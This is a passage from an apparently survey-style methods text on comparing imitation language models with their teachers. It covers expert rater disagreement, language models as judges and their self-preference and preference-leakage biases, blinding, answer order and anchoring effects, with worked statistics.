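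Some features of the study may have helped the fine-tuned model. Its passages were compared with imitations by MFA writers, who were paid $75 per passage, rather than with writing by the authors themselves, and the task did not require it to sustain a plot. The conditions also differed in more than fine-tuning, since only GPT-4o was fine-tuned, and only for 30 of the 50 authors.

Style was part of what the fine-tuned fiction models were supposed to learn, so if an expert reader prefers a model's imitation of Han Kang, the training has worked. But when a reader prefers a medical answer because it sounds like ChatGPT, the style may have hidden a mistake. We therefore can't infer from the fiction results how doctors would rate a model that had learned ChatGPT's tone but not its medical knowledge.

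### Why experts disagree

MFA writers agreed fairly well about prose, but three psychiatrists did not agree as well about chatbots' answers on mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models without being told which model had written each one. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. They had detailed descriptions of every score and had practised together for 90 minutes.

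The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for the eight qualities and was 0.27 overall, so almost three quarters of the overall variation came from the raters and measurement error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 indicates poor agreement.

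Averaging several raters makes the result more stable. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.269 and three raters, the reliability of the average rating is 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.52, which is fair by the same convention. But a stable average is useful only if it measures something the evaluator wants to know, and the psychiatrists had different ideas of what makes a good answer.

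The experts disagreed most about whether answers made the chatbot's limits clear. Expert C gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. An average of 3 would describe neither expert's view. More practice might have exposed this difference earlier, but it could not have shown which standard was right.

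These figures don't show how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed about which of two answers was better. Expert A's scores were about half a point higher than C's on average, and such a difference lowers the ICC even if both experts rank the answers in the same order. A pairwise comparison removes that problem but not the difference in standards. Suppose a teacher model always reminds users that it is an AI, while the imitation model only recommends seeing a doctor. C would prefer the teacher on this point every time, and A might see no difference, so the result would depend on which expert the evaluator hired.

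Experts also disagree with their own earlier scores. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals that a system had generated from patents. When experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one. The paper doesn't report how many scores this includes, but all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight.

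Asking experts for their criteria may not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. This is weak evidence, because the model or the method may have caused the drop, and the experts described their criteria only after scoring. But it suggests that evaluators should look at how experts rate real answers before relying on what they say they value.

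In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear instructions from disagreement that reflects people's values and experience. They recommend reducing the first kind and preserving the second. They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one study of television violence, researchers defined categories so strictly that coders agreed well, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

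Whether domain experts can settle the verdict on an imitation model often depends on whether evidence could resolve their disagreement. Two doctors who disagree about the maximum dose of a drug can look it up, but that may not help if they disagree about whether a frightened patient should hear the prognosis before the treatment options.

### A large expert comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, is a recent example of a large blind expert comparison. It has 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, and the published comparisons used 220 of them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, after passing an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. A typical task is to produce a finished document, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and often comes with reference files.

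Other experts from the same occupation then read the request and reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and gave written reasons. In these 2025 results, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as equal to or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because style could identify a model, and Grok's work occasionally included its own name.

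Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time by the paper's measure. It counts a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|).

Two identical verdicts count as full agreement, a tie against a win or loss as half, and opposite verdicts as none.

This figure includes agreement by chance. Suppose graders prefer the professional's work in 55% of cases and the model's in 35%, and declare a tie in 10%. Two graders who chose at random in these proportions would score 52.5% on the same measure. Correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does gives (0.71 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.39. The proportions are invented, but the result would be similar for any fairly even contest. Experienced professionals with plenty of time thus agreed moderately well about work in their own field.

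Agreement figures from different studies may use different measures. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used language models instead of experts to judge GDPval tasks, and reports that three of them agreed with each other in 72% to 77% of cases. It counts only exact matches, so these figures do not show that the models agreed more than the experts did.

OpenAI also asked more experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of their ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's work. About 29% of ratings called the model's work bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. The rating categories mention the model and the original grader, so if the new experts saw them in that form, they were not blind and may have hesitated to contradict a colleague. A single expert's verdict is therefore not a safe standard for judging a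 single answer, even if it is reasonably informative across hundreds.

#### Time, money and specialty

GDPval's graders took more than an hour per comparison on average. For each model, three experts graded each of three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. Even at one hour each, that is about 2,000 hours. The paper's estimates of grading time and cost imply a wage of about $47 an hour, so grading one model would cost roughly $94,000, almost 19 times what the Berkeley group spent on all its crowd ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues add that median wages probably understate what experts this experienced would charge.

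Shorter texts cost far less. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA writers $7.50 per quality comparison and $10 per style comparison. The translators in the parity study received $188.75 for 55 articles and 120 sentences, or just over $1 per comparison. An evaluator can also save money by using experts only for the prompts that need them.

Rushing experts to save money defeats the purpose of hiring them, because an expert has little time to check a citation at two minutes per comparison, the pace of the graduates in Wu and Aji's study. Asking experts to judge answers outside their specialty could be just as damaging. A tax lawyer who reads an answer about evicting a tenant may know little more than a careful layperson, yet feel confident enough not to check it.

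### Choosing experts and settling their disagreements

Someone who plans an expert comparison of an imitation model and its teacher can proceed as follows:

1. Sort the prompts by specialty and recruit for those specialties. "Medicine" is too broad if half the prompts concern children's vaccinations and the other half heart surgery. Ask candidates which prompts they could answer without looking anything up, and give them only those.
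2. Test the candidates on planted errors, as with crowdworkers, but take the errors from their own specialty.
3. Run a short pilot in which the experts explain their verdicts. Fix unclear instructions, and write down any standards on which they differ.
4. Give every pair to at least two experts, who work separately and record a verdict and a reason.
5. Where the experts disagree, find out what they disagree about and check whatever evidence can settle.

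Even experienced professionals can fail an attention check. Läubli and colleagues shuffled most of the words in some translations to catch careless raters, and had to replace one professional translator who did badly on these items. An evaluator could also test raters' knowledge by planting a false claim. In an answer about when uranium dating of a cave deposit fails, the claim could be that the method works only up to about 50,000 years. That is roughly the limit of radiocarbon dating, while uranium dating reaches back several hundred thousand years. A geologist who works with such deposits should notice the error, but a historian may well accept the figure because it sounds familiar.

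Evaluators should use the pilot to find differences like the one between the psychiatrists. If experts disagree about whether a medical answer must include a reminder that it comes from an AI, the evaluator can set one rule for everyone or let each expert apply their own standard, with the results reported separately. The evaluator should choose before anyone knows which model the choice favours.

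At least two experts are needed because with only one, the evaluator can't distinguish a fault in the answer from a mistake by the expert. The experts should record their verdicts before discussing them, since agreement reached through discussion is weak evidence of how clear the difference was. Kraus and Kroll advise against reporting bare percentages of agreement. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when different people rate different items, as usually happens when experts are matched to prompts.

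To settle a disagreement between two experts, the evaluator asks each to name the sentence that decided the verdict and, if that sentence makes a factual claim, to give a source. A third expert then checks the claim without knowing which model made it. If the experts accept the same facts but weigh them differently, the evaluator should report the pair as unresolved.

Suppose two experts rate 100 pairs and agree on 70, preferring the teacher in 40, the imitation model in 20, and calling 10 ties. Of the 30 disagreements, 18 are about facts, and checking those facts resolves 14 pairs in favour of the teacher and 4 in favour of the imitation model. In the other 12, the experts apply different standards. The teacher then has 54 wins and the imitation model 24, with 10 ties and 12 unresolved pairs. Even if all 12 went to the imitation model, it would have only 36 wins, so the teacher's lead in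 these 100 pairs doesn't depend on whose standards are right. If the teacher had led by only 41 to 37, the unresolved pairs could have reversed the result, and the evaluator should report that the verdict depends on which expert one asks.

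## Language models as judges in place of experts

Hiring professionals to compare one model's work with professional work would cost tens of thousands of dollars if they took as long as GDPval's graders did, and they would still disagree about many of the answers. A model can judge the same answers for a small fraction of the price. For an imitation model, however, the most capable judge available is often the model it was trained to imitate, or a related one.

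### How a model judge compares two answers

The evaluator gives the judge a prompt containing the question, the two answers labelled A and B, and an instruction such as "decide which answer is more accurate". The judge replies with "A", "B" or, if the instruction allows it, "tie". Some evaluators instead compare the probabilities the judge assigns to "A" and "B", which also shows how close the decision was. Unless the evaluator supplies a source, the judge can check a claim only against what it learned in training.

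*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 healthcare studies that used a language model as a judge, most often one from OpenAI. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. But that result concerned general chat, where people's preferences are a reasonable standard, so we can't infer from it whether a judge would notice a wrong dose. Evidence from 2023 was mixed. GPT-4 followed the same trend as crowdworkers in the Berkeley study but penalized planted errors more than crowdworkers did.

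### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated the two explanations by having different judges rank the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The researchers calculated

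rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is +2.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers (all judges) | How often it ranked its own answer above a competitor's | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
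| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

All eight judges were biased toward their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but its bias was moderate because the other judges usually ranked it first too. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked most competitors above itself but still placed its own answers slightly too high.

That average slightly overstates how far a judge raises its own answer. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, the other seven fall by a seventh of a place on average, so the "outside" judges rank other models' answers slightly too low. Correcting for this leaves about 1.07 places.

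The usual precautions hardly reduced the bias. It was 1.26 places when the judges received no scoring criteria, and naming the models reduced it by only 0.09, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text itself. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results show that the judges disagree in ways that favor themselves, but not which judge was right.

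*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for answers from models in the judge's own family. The study used older open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and no model judged its own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges.

Familiarity may explain much of this. The judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to other text. Controlling for this difference shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers don't claim that familiarity caused the preference, but the result matters for imitation models. Fine-tuning makes a model write more like its teacher, so the teacher will probably assign high probability to its text too.

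### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own outputs. They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged pairs of these imitation models on two public question sets.

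For each imitation model in a pair, the researchers compared its win rate when its own teacher judged with its win rate when the rival's teacher judged:

leakage = (win rate with own teacher − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates.

The leakage score for a pair is the mean of the two models' values. If each model wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

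The Mistral models trained on GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%, which in an even contest means winning about 62% of the time with one judge and 38% with the other. The Qwen models trained on the same two teachers scored 27.9%. But the scores for GPT-4o and Llama were only −0.1% and 1.7%, so a judge doesn't always favour models trained on its own output. The researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

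| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer is an imitation model of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

A copy of a copy thus benefited almost as much as a direct copy. The figure in the last row may be low partly because the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker.

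Leakage grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared. In each model family tested at several sizes, the smallest model benefited most, which is a concern because imitation models are often small. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions.

The judges did not knowingly favour their copies, since they identified text from their own imitation models only about as well as chance. A small classifier trained for the task could tell three imitation models' answers apart 82% of the time, so the text carried traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and for the Llama and Gemini pair from 18.8% to 14.6%. The score for the GPT-4o and Llama pair was already close to zero and did not fall.

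These scores compare judges with each other, so they can't show how far either judge was from the truth. A smaller test used human verdicts as the standard, with GPT-4 judging answers from imitation models of OpenAI systems, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Li and colleagues calculated

error bias = share of the copy's losses that the judge called wins − share of its wins that the judge called losses.

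The result favoured the imitation models by 17.8 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence that a related judge overrates imitation models, though part of the bias could come from GPT-4's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. Rewriting the answers did not help here.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), used one judge to label the training data for a search system and a different one to evaluate it. Under the independent judge, the student scored 0.771 on a measure of ranking quality and its teacher scored 0.577. An independent judge therefore doesn't always rate a student below its teacher, though we can't infer from this how chatbots would fare. The researchers acknowledge that the two judges may still share training data.

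When a teacher model compares its own answers with its copy's, self-preference should favour the teacher and leakage should favour the copy. None of these experiments reports the net effect. If the copy is compared with the base model or an unrelated model instead, only leakage applies, and the teacher will probably overrate the copy.

### How far judges agree with specialists

An unrelated judge may still lack an expert's knowledge. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested this with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 25 prompts from its field. GPT-4 and ten crowdworkers per field judged the same pairs.

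| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Crowdworkers with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

With two options, random guessing would produce about 50% agreement. GPT-4's verdicts were closer to the crowdworkers' than to those of the experts it was meant to replace. The benefit of the expert instruction is uncertain. All of GPT-4's figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers counted agreement once per prompt. If so, the instruction changed the result for one prompt in each field.

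The written reasons help explain the disagreement. GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, while the psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems.

Those models are now old. In the newest large comparison, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare answers to questions from their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool. The three general models then judged the same pairs. The researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau:

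τ = (pairs of systems ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0.

| Judge | Average τ with the physicians | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 47% |

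The last column is (1 + τ) / 2, which assumes no ties. The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the rest.

Some of that disagreement matters little. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy, and swapping two near-equal systems lowers τ as much as swapping two very different ones. Near-ties don't explain GPT-5.5's disagreement with the physicians, though. They rated its answers lowest on all five criteria, while GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness. OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and sent out the surveys, which is a reason for caution about its win, but less so about the comparison between judges and physicians.

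Agreement between model judges and experts also varies by field and by criterion. In *Before the Action* (2026), one judge's ranking of 16 models correlated with the experts' ranking at τ = 0.97 in finance but only 0.53 in biomedicine. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts checked a model judge on 50 cases, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.77 for verdict consistency but 0.45 for factual consistency. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports at best fair agreement between model judges and one legal expert, on only 30 documents.

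A language model judge can also agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With so few pairs, the judge's true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A judge that agrees with experts 65% of the time might be good if the experts agree with each other 60% of the time, but poor if they agree 90% of the time.

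### A medical imitation model that no expert rated

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2 7B on 5,000 patient-doctor conversations. They state in the methods section that ChatGPT wrote the conversations, which makes the result an imitation model, although they describe the conversations as authentic in the abstract.

On 84 test conversations, the fine-tuned model's answers were closer to the reference answers by all five measures of text similarity. ROUGE-1, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.22. GPT-4 then scored both models' answers to 20 questions on a scale of 1 to 5, without being told which model wrote each answer.

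| Criterion | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Helpfulness | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| Relevance | 2.75 | 2.60 |

The researchers overstate this result by calling it a profound disagreement. None of the differences in GPT-4's scores is statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. The two methods also measured different things. If ChatGPT also wrote the reference answers, as the description of the data suggests, the similarity scores show that the model learned to write like ChatGPT, not that its advice improved.

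GPT-4 did not rate the imitation model higher, even though it is related to ChatGPT. With only 20 questions, this is weak evidence against leakage. Sun and colleagues had hoped for a review by medical experts but lacked the time, so nobody knows how fine-tuning affected the quality of the model's advice.

### When a model judge can stand in for an expert

The judge should be unrelated to the teacher. The evidence for this is good, since both self-preference and leakage appeared across several model families. The evaluator should choose a judge from another developer and check whether that developer used the teacher's outputs in training, though this information often isn't public.

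Combining judges from several model families is a possible fallback, but the evidence for it is mixed. Feng and colleagues' three-model jury did worse than two of its members, and *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which juries brought only limited improvement. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites another in which a panel of small judges tracked human raters better than one large judge. Evaluators should therefore report each judge's verdict as well as the combined one.

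A reference answer or search could supply knowledge that the judge lacks, but little is known about how much either helps. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, reference answers changed the amount of self-preference but did not clearly remove it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes judges that look up clinical guidelines or drug references. The comparisons by Szymanski and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues tested neither reference answers nor search. An expert should write or check any reference answer, because if the teacher model wrote it, the judge would reward the imitation model for resembling its teacher.

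The judge should see every pair of answers in both orders. Awuni and colleagues found that their judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order was reversed. Choosing at random would change the winner in only 50% of pairs, so the judges were often responding to position. Newer models may be more consistent, but checking takes only a second run.

Evaluators often count such reversals as ties, which can make an imitation model look as good as its teacher. Suppose a judge reverses itself on 55 of 100 pairs, and the teacher wins 40 of the other 45. The imitation model is then "equal or better" in 60% of comparisons, although it won only five. Reversals should therefore have their own row in the results.

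The evaluator should validate the judge on pairs of answers that experts have already compared, drawn from the same field and the same two models as the evaluation. *AI Consilium* recommends doing this for each criterion separately, because a judge that recognizes completeness may not recognize unsafe advice. At least two experts should label each pair without seeing the judge's verdict, because it could sway them. The evaluator can then check whether the judge agrees with the experts as often as they agree with each other.

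High agreement is not enough if the judge's errors mostly favour one model. Suppose experts have settled on a winner in 180 pairs.

| | Judge prefers the teacher | Judge prefers the copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts prefer the teacher** | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| **Experts prefer the copy** | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| **Total** | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 138 pairs (77%), but it favours the teacher and the copy equally often, whereas the experts preferred the teacher twice as often as the copy. It wrongly favours the copy in 30% of the teacher's wins, and the teacher in only 10% of the copy's wins.

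The evaluator can use these error rates to correct the judge's verdicts on new pairs. If the judge picks the copy in a share s of them, the estimated share that experts would give the copy is

(s − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30),

where 0.90 is the share of the copy's real wins that the judge recognizes. If the judge picks the copy in 45% of 1,000 new pairs, the estimate is 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%. Li and colleagues found that a related method, which also adjusts the judge using held-out examples, reduced GPT-4's error bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

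This correction works only if the new prompts resemble the validated ones. It also magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates, especially when the two numbers in the denominator are close together. If the judge picked the copy equally often whether or not the experts did, its verdicts would contain no information about the experts' choices.

A model judge that fails validation may still save experts time. Szymanski and colleagues suggest using model judges to eliminate the weakest of many models, then having experts compare the rest. A developer with twenty versions of an imitation model could narrow them to three this way, but experts would still have to decide whether the best of the three matches its teacher.

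## Blinding: what to hide from raters and how to check that it stayed hidden

Crowdworkers, experts and model judges can all be swayed by facts unrelated to an answer's quality. Blinding hides such facts, but "the raters were blind" can mean several things. An evaluator can hide the systems' names, whether a person or a machine wrote an answer, what result the researchers expect, and how others have voted. The order of the answers is always visible, so the evaluator has to randomize or reverse it. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* covers 142 evaluations, of which 80 gave no information about blinding, 41 reported it and 20 were unblinded.

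### The name of the system

A rater who expects ChatGPT to be right may read its answers less critically. Hiding the models' names prevents this, and also prevents bias against a little-known copy.

The largest measured effects come from model judges. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for ten titles. The three models then chose the best post for each title, with no names, true names or false names attached. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without names, 60% under its own name and 18.5% under the name "Gemini". Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without names, 11.3% under its own name and 51.4% under the name "Claude".

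The text was the same each time, so the names must have caused most of these changes. The test used only ten titles, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Other judges seem less sensitive to names. Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference in eight newer judges and found that naming the models hardly changed it.

No experiment seems to have shown people a teacher's and a copy's answers under swapped names. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* comes closest. It attributed health advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The stated source had a clear but small effect on how credible people found the advice, explaining about 3% of the variation not explained by other factors.

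### Human or machine author

Many more experiments have tested whether people mark down text because they think a machine wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed Mechanical Turk workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model. Some workers saw the pairs without labels, some with correct labels and others with swapped labels. Each percentage in the table is based on about 1,800 ratings.

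| Task | Chose the human text, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Average of correct and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 48.2% |
| Summarizing | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 42.2% |
| Persuading | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 47.7% |

Correct labels raised the human texts' share by 15 to 16 percentage points compared with no labels, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22. Zhu and colleagues report a preference of over 30%, which is a relative increase, such as the rise from 48.8% to 64.8%. The last column, which is not in their paper, is close to the result without labels. An evaluator who can't hide the source could therefore swap the labels in half of the comparisons and average the results, if the deception is ethically acceptable.

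Effects are usually smaller when people rate one text at a time. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable when they thought it came from a human rather than an AI. If we picked one rating at random from each group, the "human" advice would score higher about 58% of the time. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

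A label can also hide a real difference. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* independently varied the actual and stated sources of medical replies. Readers found the chatbot's replies more empathic than the physicians', and found any reply more empathic if they believed a physician had written it. The two effects did not interact, so the chatbot's replies scored highest when readers thought a physician had written them.

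This bias matters less when both answers come from language models and the raters know it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that labeling a chatbot as AI had no meaningful effect on how far it changed people's views on a policy, although 97.8% of participants remembered the label. People probably assume that a chatbot is an AI even without a label.

Telling raters that every text is machine-written can still shift their scores. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) describes a test in which some readers were told that all the synopses were by AI, although people had written half. These readers gave both kinds lower marks for readability and higher marks for attractiveness. An imitation model's scores from such a study are therefore not comparable with scores from raters who knew nothing about the authors.

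### The hypothesis and the order of answers

Raters who know that a study is meant to expose an imitation model's weaknesses may look for faults until they find some. If the model's developers recruited them, they may be generous instead. The evaluator can tell raters only that the study compares answers from different assistants.

For the medical study *AI in the Hot Seat*, researchers collected advice on emergency heart cases from seven language models and five physicians. They told the 30 evaluators that the study compared twelve physicians in training, which hid both the hypothesis and the fact that machines had written most of the answers. No comparison group of evaluators knew the truth, so the study does not show how much the cover story changed the scores.

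Answer order has little effect on people but a large effect on some model judges. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second answer by 5.1%, which may be partly because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), model judges decided between 8% and 84% of items by order alone, with a median of 40%.

Showing every pair in both orders stops position from favouring one model, but it doesn't restore the lost information. A judge that always picks the first answer gives each model half of the wins. If p is the share of pairs decided by order and c is the teacher's share of wins in the rest, the teacher's overall share is

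0.5 × p + c × (1 − p).

Suppose the teacher wins 80% of the pairs that the judge decides by content. If the judge decides 8% of all pairs by order, the teacher's overall share is 78%. The share falls to 68% if the judge decides 40% of pairs by order, and to 55% if it decides 84% that way, which looks like near parity.

### Other raters' verdicts

People who see a verdict before giving their own tend to move towards it, a bias called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this in a preregistered experiment (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025). Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

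Without help, the crowd chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. Other crowdworkers, who saw GPT-4's choices as suggestions, chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. The suggestions influenced workers even when they were told that an AI had made them. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster than unaided workers, but they felt more confident.

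Anchoring also inflated the usual signs of reliability. All five workers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its themes when unaided and on up to 38% when they saw its choices. Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against the crowd's labels, treating those as the correct answers. GPT-4's labels were the same each time, but its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

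A study of citations provides similar but less clear evidence. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to judge whether a cited passage supported a sentence in a model's answer fully, partly or not at all. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of items when they worked from scratch and on 72% when they saw and edited its labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.33 and 0.57 respectively.

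The two conditions covered different topics, 22 in one and 14 in the other, so some of the increase may come from easier topics. GPT-4o's labels may also have helped the annotators avoid mistakes. An independent person later reviewed 537 disagreements and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original annotator (51% to 31% among the items labelled from scratch).

When annotators worked from scratch, they answered "no support" where GPT-4o had answered "partial support" on 15.1% of items. When they edited GPT-4o's label instead, this fell to 8.5%. But the share of items that GPT-4o labeled "full support" and annotators labeled "no support" stayed at about 6%. Annotators apparently still rejected labels they thought were plainly wrong but accepted borderline ones. Many comparisons between a good imitation model and its teacher are borderline, so showing raters a verdict could have a large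 effect on those comparisons.

If a judge related to the teacher overrates the imitation model, showing its verdicts to experts could pass the bias on to them. The experts' labels would then appear to validate the judge. Raters should therefore submit their own verdicts before seeing the judge's.

### Why blind raters can still miss a gap

Blinding removes bias from knowing a model's name, but it doesn't give raters knowledge of the subject. The Berkeley crowdworkers were blinded when they gave the imitation model its rating of about 70%. Raters who don't know the subject have almost nothing to judge by when an imitation model has the same style as the model it copies.

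Suppose that in 40 of 100 pairs the imitation model's answer contains a serious error and the teacher's does not, and that in the other 60 the two answers are equally good. Raters who see no difference pick at random.

| Raters | Errors noticed | Teacher preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters, blind | 4 of 40 | 4 + 48 = 52% |
| Experts, blind | 36 of 40 | 36 + 32 = 68% |
| Lay raters who see the names | 4 of 40 | 52 + 17 = 69% |

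In the last row, the teacher's famous name adds an assumed 17 points, about as much as the "human" label in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Lay raters who see the names then reach almost the same result as the experts, but only out of prejudice. Swapping the names would lower the lay raters' figure to about 35% and leave the blind experts' figure unchanged. So when a gap disappears after blinding, the models may be equal, or the raters may have had no reason besides the name to prefer the teacher.

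Knowledgeable raters can still find differences when they are blinded. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians who did not know the source of each answer rated human-written answers to complex medical questions as more reliable than language models' answers. The difference was small, and the paper tested several other qualities at the same time, so this result could be due to chance.

### How raters can identify a model anyway

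Blinding fails most simply when an answer names the model that wrote it. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write prompts and vote on the answers of two unnamed models, anyone can ask "Who are you?" *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used this question to identify 64 unreleased models from 10 companies. The site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. An evaluator who supplies the prompts can instead search the answers for names. An imitation model may have learned to call itself ChatGPT, so a name in an answer could also mislead raters about which model wrote it.

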